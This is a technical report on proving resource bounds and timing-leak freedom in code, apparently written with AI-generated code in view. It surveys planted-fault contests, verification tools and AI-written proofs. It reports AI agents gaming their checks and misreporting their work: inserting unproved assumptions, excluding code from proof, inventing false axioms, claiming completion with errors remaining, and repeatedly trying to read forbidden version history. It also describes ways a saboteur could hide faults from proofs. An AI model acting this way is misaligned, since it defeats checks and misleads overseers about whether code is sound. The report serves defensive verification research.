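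Some programs need random numbers, for example to generate the key. The specification can then treat the random numbers as inputs from a separate, trusted source and require the output to be a fixed function of all the inputs. It should also fix how many random numbers the program draws, because a program that can discard one number and draw another can again choose between outputs.

### What a proof about the code can't catch

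Constant-time proofs, rules on data flow and proofs about choices all depend on labels that mark which data is secret. If an AI writes the labels along with the code, it can label a key public, and the code will pass these checks even if it leaks the key.

Some wrong labels are harder to spot. Suppose a program computes a key from a random number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can compute the key, but labeling the seed public may seem harmless because it isn't the key itself. Jaeger and Hardin note that systems that control access to data rely on similar labels, whose origin is "generally unclear". The labels are part of the specification, so someone other than the code's author should write or at least review them. Review is easier with a tool that treats all data as secret by default, because the reviewer only has to read the list of exceptions.

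A flawed algorithm can also be part of the specification, as in the well-known case of Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST recommended. Its specification contains constants with no clear explanation. Whoever chose them could keep a matching secret and use it to predict the generator's future output from a long enough sample of earlier output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the US National Security Agency had steered the standard. A verified implementation would have reproduced this weakness. Finding it requires studying the algorithm and asking where the constants came from.

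Contradictions are also dangerous, because anything can be proved from them. Jaeger and Hardin write a specification that requires one number to be both 0 and 1, and most B tools report it as "100% proven". The mistake would come to light later, when B requires an implementation, because no program can satisfy the specification. A false assumption about some other component is harder to notice.

For example, someone might try to express the security of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length code, by assuming that no two inputs share a code. That is impossible, because there are more inputs than codes. Someone can still write a program under this assumption, but its proof is worthless. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore first ask for an example that satisfies all its assumptions.

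A program can also leak information through something the hardware model omits, such as power use. Moving a valuable key to a small separate device helps against this only if no outsider can measure the device's power use.

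## What happened when planted faults were put to such tools?

Between 2015 and 2019, two companies hid faults in Java programs and nine other teams tried to find them. The US military research agency DARPA funded this work through a project called Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC). All the faults concerned side channels or the excessive use of time, memory or disk space. DARPA's official description, *STAC*, says the project focused on these because attackers will turn to weaknesses in the algorithms themselves as defences make older kinds of fault harder to exploit. No language model took part, but STAC was close to a direct test of whether analysts can find such faults when the programmer has tried to hide them.

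### How the contest worked

CyberPoint International's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) describes 16 applications with more than 50 planted faults. Raytheon BBN Technologies' *Developing Algorithms that Leak or Explode in Complexity (DALEC)* (2019) describes another 41 programs. Eight research teams built new analysis tools, and a control team used existing ones. Over seven rounds, the teams received compiled programs without source code and had a limited time to answer specific questions, such as whether an attacker could make a program run for more than 30 seconds by sending it a certain number of bytes, or recover a secret within a certain number of operations. "No" was the right answer to some of the questions.

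A toy program from the first round had such a fault in its hash table, which spreads keys over many buckets so that finding a key usually means checking only a few. If an attacker chooses 100,000 keys that all fall into the same bucket, adding them one by one can take 0 + 1 + … + 99,999 comparisons, or about 5 billion. The program took 42 seconds to process a file of such keys and 1.4 seconds for a harmless file of the same size.

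Other faults had rarer triggers. *J-Viz* (2016) describes an image-processing program that became about a hundred times slower when a colour's red, green and blue values added up to 30. Only 496 of the 16.8 million possible colours do, so a random image of a million pixels would contain about 30 such pixels. J-Viz draws a program's code as a graph, which in this case highlighted the deeply nested loop that contained the fault. In another STAC program, an analyst used J-Viz to find a loop that checked a password one character at a time.

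### What the analysts missed

The control team's accuracy varied between 71% and 90% in most rounds, according to Two Six Labs' *Baselining Algorithmic and Side-Channel Issues with Challenges Exploitation (BASIC)* (2019). In the last round it was 77%, but this figure hides a large difference between two kinds of question:

| Last round | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The program had the fault in question | 30 | 16 |
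| The program did not have it | 30 | 30 |

The team raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the faults. In 13 of the 43 cases (30%) where it answered "no", the program did contain the fault.

The new research tools had no clear advantage. In the sixth round, the control team beat every research team working alone. The research teams did better in the last round, when they worked together, but CyberPoint International thinks the two sides were closer than the scores suggest, partly because the control team had misread a description that affected two questions. The scores measure people using a mixture of tools, and CyberPoint International believes the teams searched for side channels mainly by watching programs run, so the scores can't be read as detection rates for proofs.

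Every team missed a leak in a program for ordering pizza. The program's response time depended on a secret confirmation number, with random noise added, but the size of a network packet revealed the amount of noise. In a simplified version, the delay in milliseconds is ten times a secret digit plus a random number from 0 to 90, and the packet's size equals that random number. A delay of 110 milliseconds fits any digit from 2 to 9, but if the packet's size is 40, the digit must be 7. The teams examined times and sizes but never combined them.

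A proof that compares two runs fails even if nobody has spotted this trick, because two runs with the same random number but different digits have different delays.

The teams also missed a padding leak like the one in older versions of OpenSSL. An attacker could use it to recover a message byte by byte. The analysts concentrated on code that handled the secret directly. They briefly considered the encryption but looked only at the key exchange. They then correctly declared a repaired version safe, although they hadn't noticed the leak in the original. Some of the correct "no" answers may therefore be weak evidence of the analysts' ability to detect leaks.

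Two of the faults that no team found concerned resource use. In one, a voting program could receive an answer that contained itself, and would then follow the reference in an endless loop. The other, in a decompression program, required two mistakes. The program kept reading values after the end of a file, and a counting error disabled the check that should have stopped it. Because both programs can exceed their time limits, no sound proof could have shown that they stay within them.

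The companies designed many of these faults to defeat the tools. CyberPoint International spread faults over distant parts of the code, added harmless nested loops as decoys, and rewrote programs automatically so that comparing two versions wouldn't reveal the difference. After learning that the teams were relying more on analysing code without running it, the company adopted a programming pattern that makes such analysis harder. An AI with information about how its code will be checked could hide faults in the same ways.

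### Faults that nobody planted

Both companies also introduced faults by accident, although they were experts in these kinds of faults and tried to avoid them. All seven teams that examined one of CyberPoint International's last programs found a memory fault that the company hadn't intended. Another accidental fault was in a widely used library for uploading files. A request whose stated size was larger than the data it contained could apparently make the program wait forever, much as a false size in an archive's header made lean-zip run out of memory. Programs from five rounds included the library, but no team reported the fault.

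The companies also misjudged what an attacker could do. CyberPoint International believed that one attack on the voting program needed 462 bytes to log in and 510 bytes for each of eight registration keys, a total of 4,542. It therefore set a limit of 4,000 bytes and considered the program safe. The analysts got under the limit by keeping one encrypted connection open instead of setting up a new one for each key. A safety argument based on the best known attack can fail this way, whereas a proved bound covers every input.

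Raytheon BBN Technologies concludes that because programmers so easily introduce such faults by accident, an insider who plants one can plausibly claim it was a mistake. The same applies to an AI. The company also found that excessive resource use was the easiest kind of fault to plant, but also the easiest to detect.

Accidental faults are still common in major software, so a planted one would be hard to single out. *ShadowProbe* (2026) used a language model to find code whose running time might grow too fast, then measured the running time. It found 162 previously unknown faults in five projects, including the standard versions of Python and Java, and developers have confirmed 84 of them.

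### Themis and its alarms

Themis, which allows resource use to differ by up to ε between two runs, gives a better idea of what proofs can do. Chen and colleagues tested it on some of the STAC programs and on ordinary software.

The user lists the secrets, chooses ε and says whether to measure time or the size of responses. Themis then runs a taint analysis, which marks every value that may depend on a secret. Only methods that read marked values go to the second stage, which takes more computation. In one set of programs, this reduced the average number of methods to analyze in that stage from 479 to 15.

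The second stage uses a relational logic to compare two runs, with a counter for the resource use of each. Suppose a program contains this loop, where n and k are public:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    consume i units
    i = i + k
```

The total is k × (0 + 1 + 2 + …), which is hard for an automatic prover to work out, but Themis doesn't need to. It starts by assuming that every variable has the same value in both runs, then drops that assumption for any variable where it isn't true at the start or where a pass through the loop could break it. Here i, k and the counters stay equal, so the totals are equal too. When Chen and colleagues switched this method off, Themis could verify only 10 of 20 safe programs.

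The first test compared Themis with an earlier tool, Blazer, on 22 small programs, half of which had a leak. Six came from STAC and were leaky and repaired versions of three functions, two that raise numbers to a secret power and one that compares passwords. Themis classified all 22 programs correctly. It took 7.7 seconds on average, against 377 for Blazer, but a single program accounts for most of that difference.

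The second test used 20 versions of larger programs with known leaks, most of them real Java software:

| Allowed difference ε | Leaky versions detected | Safe versions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| 64 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 |

Themis measures time in Java bytecode instructions. The five rejected programs still had small differences in resource use that their developers considered impractical to exploit. Setting ε to 64 removes these alarms, but it also lets a saboteur introduce a deliberate difference of up to 64 instructions.

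Chen and colleagues then ran Themis on seven widely used applications with ε set to 10. It reported seven leaks in four of them, and developers confirmed and fixed five within a day. One was in the web server Jetty, which checked passwords with Java's ordinary string comparison, which stops at the first mismatch. The developers of OpenMRS, a medical records system, rejected another report because their database stores passwords in scrambled form, which Themis couldn't detect.

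These results are much better than the STAC analysts', but the tasks weren't the same. Chen and colleagues knew where the leaks were in the first two tests, and nobody had designed those programs to defeat Themis. A malicious author could exploit some of its limitations. Themis can miss a leak if the program chooses at run time which code to call, a Java feature known as reflection. It also has difficulty with exceptions, which the padding leak in STAC relied on, and it depends on the user's list of secrets being complete.

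Other researchers couldn't easily test these limits because Themis wasn't available. *DifFuzz* (2018), a later tool that searches for side channels by running programs on generated inputs, was therefore compared with Themis only on the published benchmarks.

### A backdoor that slowed down logins

The best-known backdoor to be exposed by its resource use was found without an analysis tool designed for the purpose. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database on a Linux machine when he noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8.

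Freund traced the delay to xz, a compression library that the login program loaded indirectly on some versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust had hidden a backdoor in xz that let anyone with the right secret key run commands on an affected machine. Freund found the backdoor before most major Linux distributions had included it in their stable releases.

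The extra half-second was a side effect of how the backdoor installed itself, and a more careful author might have avoided it. A resource bound might not have caught the delay, since a limit of one second per login would have allowed the software with or without the backdoor. Freund noticed the delay only because he happened to be measuring at the time and knew roughly what to expect.

A proof about the public source code could also have missed the backdoor. The attacker hid the backdoor's machine code in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository. To rule out this kind of attack, a proof has to cover the program that people run.

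### Tests with AI on the defending side

More recent tests have used AI to find planted faults. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest, seven teams' automated systems had to find and repair faults planted in 54 million lines of code. The scoring rewarded quick repairs and the analysis of bug reports, so the contest didn't test whether a system could prove that no faults remained.

Secondary accounts of a 2026 project by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe a small comparison of testing and proof, using seven bugs planted in a Python interpreter. Proof reportedly caught all seven, five of which random testing had missed. But the property proved was freedom from crashes, so a bug that made the interpreter slow or leaked a secret through its timing could have gone undetected.

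No AI in these cases planted a resource fault or a timing leak for a formal tool to find. The STAC programs could be a starting point for such an experiment, since both companies have published theirs. However, current models may have been trained on them, so a fair test would need new programs, written by a model that has been told which tool will check them.

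## Can an AI write the proofs for its own code?

An AI that writes code can also write the proof that the code is correct, fast enough or free of leaks. The proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In Lean, every proof ends up as a complete record of its steps, and a small program called Lean's kernel checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. This checking takes no ingenuity, though finding the proof can. For insertion sort, someone had to think of placing credit on pairs of items, but confirming that the credit is enough takes only algebra.

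Other tools depend on more software. GNATprove, which verifies programs in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada, and Verus, which verifies Rust, turn a program and its specification into many logical statements called proof obligations. They pass these to automatic solvers, which are large programs and have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the solvers' answers. With these checkers, Verus's results on the Rust packages tested no longer depended on its solver, Z3, being correct. Users must still trust the proof kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and the paper concludes that people should now concentrate on the specifications.

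### What the checker doesn't judge

A checker can't determine whether a theorem is the one somebody wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

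Proof tools also let users assume a statement without proving it, so that they can work on one part of a proof at a time. An unfinished proof can therefore look finished. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build verified Lean projects, lists the axioms each theorem depends on and accepts only Lean's three standard ones. In one case, it rejected 28 of 53 results because the agent had used a legitimate Lean command whose answer the kernel doesn't check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a command of this kind, native_decide, which compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result. The proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct, and people have used compiler bugs to prove false statements this way.

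The third gap is code that the proof doesn't cover. An author can tell the tool to skip a function, or prove a theorem about one function while the program runs another. *Vero* includes a separate check for agents that cause the second problem.

### A prover in the loop

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, including encryption routines, the network protocols TLS and SSH, and a messaging client. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, ran the agents first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. For each component, an agent wrote tests, a specification and the code, ran GNATprove, and used its error messages to make repairs. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results. Three of the components took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

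GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations concern a hash map that a person had written and specified. For most components, the proofs show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. The agents proved functional correctness for the hash functions, the AES encryption routines and the key-exchange function X25519, but not for any complete protocol or any of the schemes meant to resist quantum computers.

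One of those newer schemes is ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber. The agent couldn't prove some of the proof obligations, so it added "pragma Assume" statements, which made GNATprove treat them as true, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places with the setting "SPARK_Mode => Off". Some code needs this setting, for example to handle network connections, so Philipp couldn't ban it outright and still relies on instructions and human review.

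Other faults involved no cheating. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
SSH requires:     HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
the agent wrote:  HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is a secret that both sides share, H is a hash of the key exchange, and X is a letter that determines which key to derive. The specification left out their order, so no proof obligation covered it and every proof passed. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work because that exchange doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

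In another scheme, FrodoKEM, the agent always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the lowest security level. Published test values for the higher levels exposed the mistake.

The agents didn't prove that any of this code is constant time. Philipp ran TIMECOP and dudect on some of it and gave the agent the result as a pass or a fail. Philipp lists constant-time results for AES, the elliptic-curve functions, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but none for the other components, including the SSH and TLS code. These tools test the compiled program, whereas the proofs cover only the source code. But Philipp warns that an agent works towards whatever check it is given, and may weaken the check if that is easier than improving the code.

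### Rules and gates

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, set out to enforce such rules automatically. Their system, CryptoProver, uses a coding agent and Verus to verify Rust libraries. They developed it on curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses and that people had already verified. For an early version, they deleted the existing proofs, leaving 1,178 open obligations, and asked the agent to prove them again. They told the agent not to invent axioms or break other modules, but the only rule they checked automatically was the one against changing the specification.

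After running for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1% of the library was proved. Sun and colleagues then audited the library by hand and found that eleven proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. The most extreme stated, without conditions, that any string of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other modules. The rule that was checked automatically held in all 451 rounds.

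The agent had been capable of honest proofs. The same model, started afresh, proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. Every invention that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. They therefore made CryptoProver start new sessions regularly, and added more automatic checks, which they call gates. The agent works in rounds, and CryptoProver rejects a round if any of these eight gates fails:

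| Gate | What makes it fail |
|---|---|
| Open obligations | The number of unproved obligations in the module hasn't fallen |
| Axioms | A new axiom has appeared |
| Specification | The fixed specification differs from the original by even one byte |
| Other modules | A file that the agent edited, or the surrounding part of the library, no longer verifies |
| Tools | The agent has changed the checking software or its settings |
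| Version history | The agent has tried to read source code from earlier versions |
| Frozen files | The agent has edited a file that was off limits |
| Forbidden constructs | The code contains more assumptions or more functions excluded from proof |

Some of the gates make up for weaknesses in others. The axiom gate checks only for new names, so an agent could get past it by rewriting an existing axiom. Freezing the files that contain the axioms prevents this. The version-history gate is there because the agent could otherwise have copied the human proofs from older versions of the library.

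In the main run, people supplied the code, the specifications of the public functions, and a library of trusted facts, and chose the order of work. The agent, running on Claude Fable 5, wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs. An AI can safely write intermediate specifications if the final theorem is fixed, because it can't prove a false one, and one that is too weak won't support the final theorem. The agent wrote a false specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample. It finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. A separate check of the whole library found no errors and confirmed that people had supplied all 48 axioms.

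Sun and colleagues gave the same task to the same model without CryptoProver's gates, search tools and control program. The model stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117.17, and reported that the work was complete, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. It also tried 38 times to look through the version history, but every attempt failed because the test machine was sealed off from the network. The comparison was a single run and doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the other tools.

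Proofs that pass on their own can also fail when combined. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues divided a file of 23 lemmas into four groups and had the agent work on them in parallel. Eleven lemmas passed on their own, but Verus rejected the combined file because some of the proofs relied on each other in a circle. Circular reasoning can prove anything, so the proofs can be trusted only after the whole program has been checked.

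Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they cover. Their result also excludes constant time and side channels, so the 11.4-hour proof does not show whether the library leaks keys through timing.

### When people leave the same gaps

Human experts have left similar gaps. Cryspen (called CE Labs in some of its critics' papers) develops the cryptographic library libcrux and has formally verified parts of it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code outside the proofs. One caused decryption failures in Signal. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, describes another case in which a verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a garbled message, but the unverified code around it crashed in response.

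After the first findings, Cryspen's co-founder Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that proofs are valuable because they let reviewers concentrate on the small part of a library that has no proofs. Most of the bugs found in the older library HACL* over nine years of use were in code without proofs, although its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

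Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports two wrong specifications and a false lemma. One of the specifications describes how ML-KEM expands compressed numbers. It should add half the divisor before dividing, so that the result is rounded correctly, but it always adds 1,664. For one-bit values the divisor is 2, so expanding 0 gives (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832 instead of 0. The program gives 0, so a proof that it meets this specification should have failed, but the build settings made the proof tool accept the module without checking it. By default, they also skipped the check of the false lemma, which states that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the file containing the lemma as fully verified.

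In all three cases the fault was in the specification or the proof, not in the running code, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's claim about bugs in the code. But they undermine the claim that the code was verified, because nobody had run these proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon managed them differently, with systematic documentation, automatic proof runs and clear statements of what the proofs cover.

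*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the proof language F*. Kobeissi wrote five programs that pass functional tests and that hax translates without a warning, although each has a security gap the proof can't reveal. One program sets a bit in a secret key when it should clear it, then tells the prover to assume the bit is clear. This contradiction lets the prover prove any claim about the rest of the function.

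Another program encrypts correctly with ChaCha20, which rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. Hax's proof library doesn't specify what a rotation does, so a weak version that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would pass too. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) credits hax with genuine proofs for loops with a fixed range and for plain arithmetic. These five programs are demonstrations, not faults in Cryspen's products, but a saboteur could use the same tricks.

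One of the five involves a leak through outputs. The signature scheme ML-DSA computes a candidate signature and tries again until the result falls within a certain range. Without this step, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures. When Kobeissi wrote, hax translated such loops in a way that prevented F* from proving anything about what they do unless the programmer added an annotation. A version with the condition reversed, which leaks the key, is essentially indistinguishable from the correct one in F*.

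Bhargavan says that Cryspen relies on careful coding to guard libcrux against timing leaks and doesn't prove that the compiled code resists side channels. Polubelova's thesis on HACL* describes proofs that the library's source code is constant time as well as functionally correct. Neither secunet's agents nor CryptoProver tried to prove that code is constant time.

### When the checker is wrong

All of these proofs also depend on a sound checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel dropped some parts of certain nested data types before checking them, so an author could hide invalid content there and prove anything. Lean's developers published a fix an hour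 after receiving the bug report.

The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language. Nanoda checked the parts that Lean dropped, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. The proof exploited both bugs. A few days later, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

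An OpenAI model soon found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe more false proofs, and nanoda caught some but accepted one. These cases came from people looking for bugs, so they don't show how often independent checking helps in ordinary use.

One of the August faults arose from Lean's runtime, which manages memory by counting the references to each object in a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a malicious file could make this counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and get a false theorem accepted. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime weren't affected.

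Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's original kernel checked the proof. Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, so Breitner also had an AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

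Checkers outside Lean have had similar faults. Linux runs small programs inside the operating system after checking that they are safe, and a system called BCF lets such a program come with a proof. *Keel* (2026) reports that BCF's checker accepted forged proofs, one only 13 steps long, and presents a verified checker that rejects them.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But secunet's and CryptoProver's agents added false or unproved assumptions during ordinary work, so checking for such assumptions is more urgent than checking for exploits.

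### Short specifications that are easy to empty

The specification for a claim about time, memory or leaks is often short enough for a person to read in full, which is an advantage when an AI writes the proof. For insertion sort, it can be a single line that allows at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For the password check, it can be a statement that the guess is public and the password is secret. Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM is much longer, and its mistakes went unnoticed for over a year.

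A short specification depends heavily on the definitions behind it. If an AI can choose which operations count towards a running-time bound, it could count only comparisons. Its sorting routine could then copy the whole list a thousand times between comparisons and still provably meet the bound. A tool that automatically assigns a weight to every operation prevents this, as long as the AI can't edit the weights.

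The specification should also give a number for the constant in the bound. If it says only that the program takes at most c × n steps for some constant c, a program that wastes a trillion steps on every item meets it, with c slightly above a trillion. The bound should also hold for every input that the program may receive. Otherwise, an AI could add the condition that the list is already sorted and prove that insertion sort needs only n − 1 comparisons.

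A single line can also empty a proof about leaks. When ct-verif compares two runs of the password check, it should assume only that the guesses are equal. Suppose the AI adds a second assumption:

```
assume guess = guess′
assume password = password′
```

The two runs are now identical, so even the early-stopping check passes. It would also pass if the AI had labelled the password public or declassified it.

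CryptoProver's approach could be adapted to prevent this. People would fix the cost model, the leakage model and the list of secrets before the agent starts, and a check would reject any round that adds an assumption or a declassification. A second check would have to confirm that the proof covers the function the program actually runs. This second check matters more for timing than for functional correctness. If an agent proves the repaired password check constant time but the program calls the early-stopping one, every functional test still passes.

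Running the same proof set-up on a program known to be bad also helps. If the early-stopping check passes as constant time, or a routine with a deliberate delay passes as meeting its time limit, something is wrong with the labels, the cost model or the assumptions.

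## How large a program can be checked, and at what cost?

The largest proofs so far about existing software are probably those that Anthropic and its partner Theorem published in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

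### From fuzz tests to theorems

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each has small test programs that pass a fuzzer's generated data to the library. Claude proved a theorem of roughly this form for 239 of these test programs:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    the test program, run on x, exits normally
```

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. The existing fuzz tests already contained a specification for each library, so nobody had to write a separate one. This is a large part of why the project could cover so many libraries.

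The theorems concern machine code for RISC-V processors, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. The machine model includes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and the relevant behaviour of Linux. It leaves out faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries when it starts.

A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Earlier projects had lower ratios. The operating-system kernel seL4 needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 to one, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for the verified compiler CompCert. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the real difference is larger than these ratios suggest. People spent 20 person-years verifying seL4,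 or about 435 lines of C per person per year, but proof length matters less when a machine writes the proof and another program checks it.

The comparison overstates the newer project's achievement, because the seL4 proof establishes full functional correctness, whereas most of Claude's theorems would still hold if a compression library returned the wrong file, as long as it didn't crash. In one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published format. The count of 239 programs leaves out others for which Anthropic published specifications that Claude couldn't prove. Claude also had to patch some of the libraries before proving anything about them. According to OpenNET, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

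The theorems offer limited protection against the faults this report is about. The theorem as stated rules out endless loops, because a program stuck in one never exits normally, but a program that takes a year to exit satisfies it. The theorem covers memory slightly better. A program that crashes when it uses up the model's fixed amount of memory violates the theorem, so a proof like this should have exposed the false archive size that crashed lean-zip. The proof doesn't show how memory use grows with the input.

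The theorem does not cover timing leaks. It concerns one run at a time, and every run of the early-stopping password check exits normally.

### Moving to ordinary computers

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with glibc, which is more complicated than the standard C library in Anthropic's proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an attempt to address this difference. Two security companies used AI models and human experts to build a model of x86 programs in Lean, starting in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had a proof that covers a whole run of a small program, from when Linux starts it until it exits.

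Even a simple program was difficult to check. Before reaching its own code, a program built with glibc for x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one in the RISC-V setting. For example, glibc compares some strings during startup, and the comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on x86, compared with 14 instructions and four branches on RISC-V.

Glibc also chooses between several versions of such routines according to the processor, so Leip's theorem assumes one specific CPU. For functional correctness, this mainly means more work, because every version should return the same answer. The problem is more serious for leakage, because two versions can return the same answer while reading memory in different patterns. A proof that one is constant time therefore doesn't apply to the other.

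### Cryptography without the leaks

The most ambitious proofs about cryptographic software also leave out timing. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The agents wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about its ARM machine code. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys can't decrypt earlier messages. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that the project took four weeks.

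According to the same report, the researchers also tested the method on old versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. The method identified the faults and showed that these versions could not be verified.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Because side channels are excluded, a version that leaked a key through its timing could still satisfy every theorem.

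People also have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what ARM instructions do. These lines are 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours.

Microsoft has made a similar choice with its cryptographic library SymCrypt. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that the team translates Rust code into Lean and proves that it gives correct results and never halts with an error. The paper also states that "we verify only functional correctness, not leakage resistance". The developers write the code in a constant-time style, then look for leaks with fuzzing and symbolic execution of the compiled program. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on the project, as saying "We are verifying code faster than we can write it", so the functional proofs are evidently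 not delaying the work.

The code written by Philipp's agents also has no constant-time proofs, and Philipp calls adding them a valuable extension. In its account of verifying its corecrypto library, Apple describes coding rules, precautions against the compiler, and a processor mode that keeps instruction times independent of the data.

Researchers can prove that a program gives correct results and resists timing attacks if the program is small enough. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of the encryption scheme ML-KEM with a proof of both properties. This version runs as fast as unverified code for the same processors, and its developers are preparing it for use on Signal's servers.

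Whole protocols are harder to check than single routines. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) points out that most tools examine single routines and miss leaks in how a protocol uses them, for example during session setup. The padding leaks in OpenSSL were of this kind. Symbolic execution also takes much more computation on large programs, because 40 independent branches in a row give 2^40 paths, or about a trillion.

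Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati limit the work by letting the user select a region of the compiled program. Their tool translates that region into a simpler form, adds a leakage contract that can include speculative execution, and extracts a model of the protocol from the result. The user has to make sure that no secret leaks outside the region.

### How far the specialised tools get

The tools for resource bounds and leaks described in earlier sections need much less proof-writing than these projects, but they often fail on ordinary code. Dall'Olio's plugin bounded only about a fifth of the functions in Arm's library until he supplied input sizes. Zhang and Barthe's tool proved only about 22% of the functions in nine cryptographic libraries constant time, mostly because it couldn't follow calls to other code.

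Companies use automatic running-time analysis where the code suits it. Airbus has used a commercial tool called aiT to calculate worst-case execution times for flight-control software, which avoids features that make timing hard to predict, such as allocating memory during a flight. Meta's analyser Infer can warn a programmer when a change makes a function's running time grow faster with input size. It works on ordinary application code, but its estimates aren't proofs.

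Constant-time tools have been less widely adopted. In 2022, Ján Jancar and colleagues published a survey of 44 developers from 27 well-known cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and how damaging they can be, but often put other work first because they expected protection to take a huge amount of time.

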